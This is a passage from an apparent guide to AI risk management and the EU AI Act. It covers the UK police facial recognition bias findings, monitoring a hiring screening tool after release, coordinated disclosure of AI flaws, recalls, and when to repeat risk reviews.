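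According to the government's account in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers knew of the bias from October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025. The Home Office did not publish it until that December. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias despite regular contact.

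The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) emphasises that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. As a safeguard, a trained user and an investigating officer look at each possible match and seek other evidence. The police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office bought a new algorithm, which it said could run without significant differences between groups, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

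In November 2026, the inspectors reported that the software still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). They also found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that some acted without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The human check was therefore failing in some of the cases where it mattered most, and the EU's order of preference ranks this kind of remedy below a change of design.

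Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but that is weak reassurance if officers don't always record that they used the software. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectors as counting 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, with 74% returning a possible match. The rate under the stricter threshold was 14%. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in the same month as the inspectors' report, promised new legislation and an independent watchdog.

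The police could have kept the higher threshold as the default and allowed a lower one for murders and missing children, with a second trained person checking every match. They could also have measured what share of the lost leads had ever identified the right person. The published accounts don't mention either step.

### Watching the system after release

Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout the system's life and to look for new risks using data from actual use. For the screening tool, the first thing to watch is each group's selection rate for each job.

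Checking twelve jobs every month at the usual 5% significance level will produce about seven false alarms a year, even if the tool is perfectly fair. The provider could treat one alert as a reason to investigate, and switch the tool off for a job only if the running total also breaks the limit.

To find out whether the tool rejects good applicants, which selection rates don't show, the employer can send one in fifty of the low-scoring applications to a recruiter who doesn't know the score. With 4,000 low scorers, the recruiter would read 80 résumés. If none of those 80 applicants deserved an interview, the share of all low scorers who did is probably below 4%.

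The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends alerts for when results in use drift from those in the tests before release, a procedure for switching the system off, and a backup to keep the work going. The backup is easy to neglect, but an employer that has let half its recruiters go can't really switch off its screening tool, even if it has a procedure for doing so.

Staff and customers also need a simple way to report incidents, including near misses such as a leaked detail that a recruiter spotted in time. Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

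### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders also find flaws and need a way to report them. Security researchers use a process called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and the developer gets time to prepare a fix before the details become public. The developer should publish a contact address, confirm that it has received a report, and say when it will answer. Researchers will also want the legal protection discussed earlier.

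The routine assumes that a fix is possible. For AI flaws that have no fix, Sinha and colleagues suggest longer delays before publication and coordination among more organisations, particularly where people have already downloaded the model and its developer can't repair their copies. But a long delay also suits a developer that would rather do nothing. One compromise is to publish early that a weakness exists and which products it affects, but withhold the instructions for exploiting it.

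Most people who notice something wrong with a hiring tool won't be researchers. An applicant who reads in the tool's explanation that she has "no management experience" after ten years as a manager has found a flaw, though she may not think of it that way. A link for reporting mistakes beside the explanation would probably bring in more useful findings than a page for security experts.

### Corrective action and recall

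A provider that confirms a serious problem can restrict the tool, return to an earlier version or recall it. Recalling online software usually means switching it off for every customer. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules. Some organisations act sooner. Essex Police, for example, paused live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

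A fix helps only future applicants unless someone reviews past decisions. In the earlier example, the tool misread the dates on two-column scans and 25 people lost interviews. The provider should rescore every scan of that kind and tell the employers which results changed. If the jobs are still open, the employers can interview those people. This requires good records, including which version of the tool scored each application.

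### When to review again

The toolkit advises teams to reassess risks when a system's model, data or use changes. A full review after every small edit would be too expensive, so the provider can decide in advance how much of the review to repeat.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Rewording the instructions to the model | The nightly tests, including matched pairs |
| A new underlying model | Both reviews in full |
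| A new permission, such as sending email | The red-team review, starting with who could misuse it |
| A new kind of job, country or language | The fairness review, and testers who know the place |
| A different interview cut-off | Selection rates at the new cut-off |
| A published attack on similar tools | That attack, with variations |
| A broken limit in monitoring | A search for the cause, then whichever review covers it |

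Some of these changes happen without the provider doing anything. The company that supplies the language model may update it, so the contract should require notice or let the provider stay on a fixed version until it has tested the new one. Similarly, if most applicants start using the same AI assistant to write their résumés, last year's test files will no longer resemble what the tool reads.
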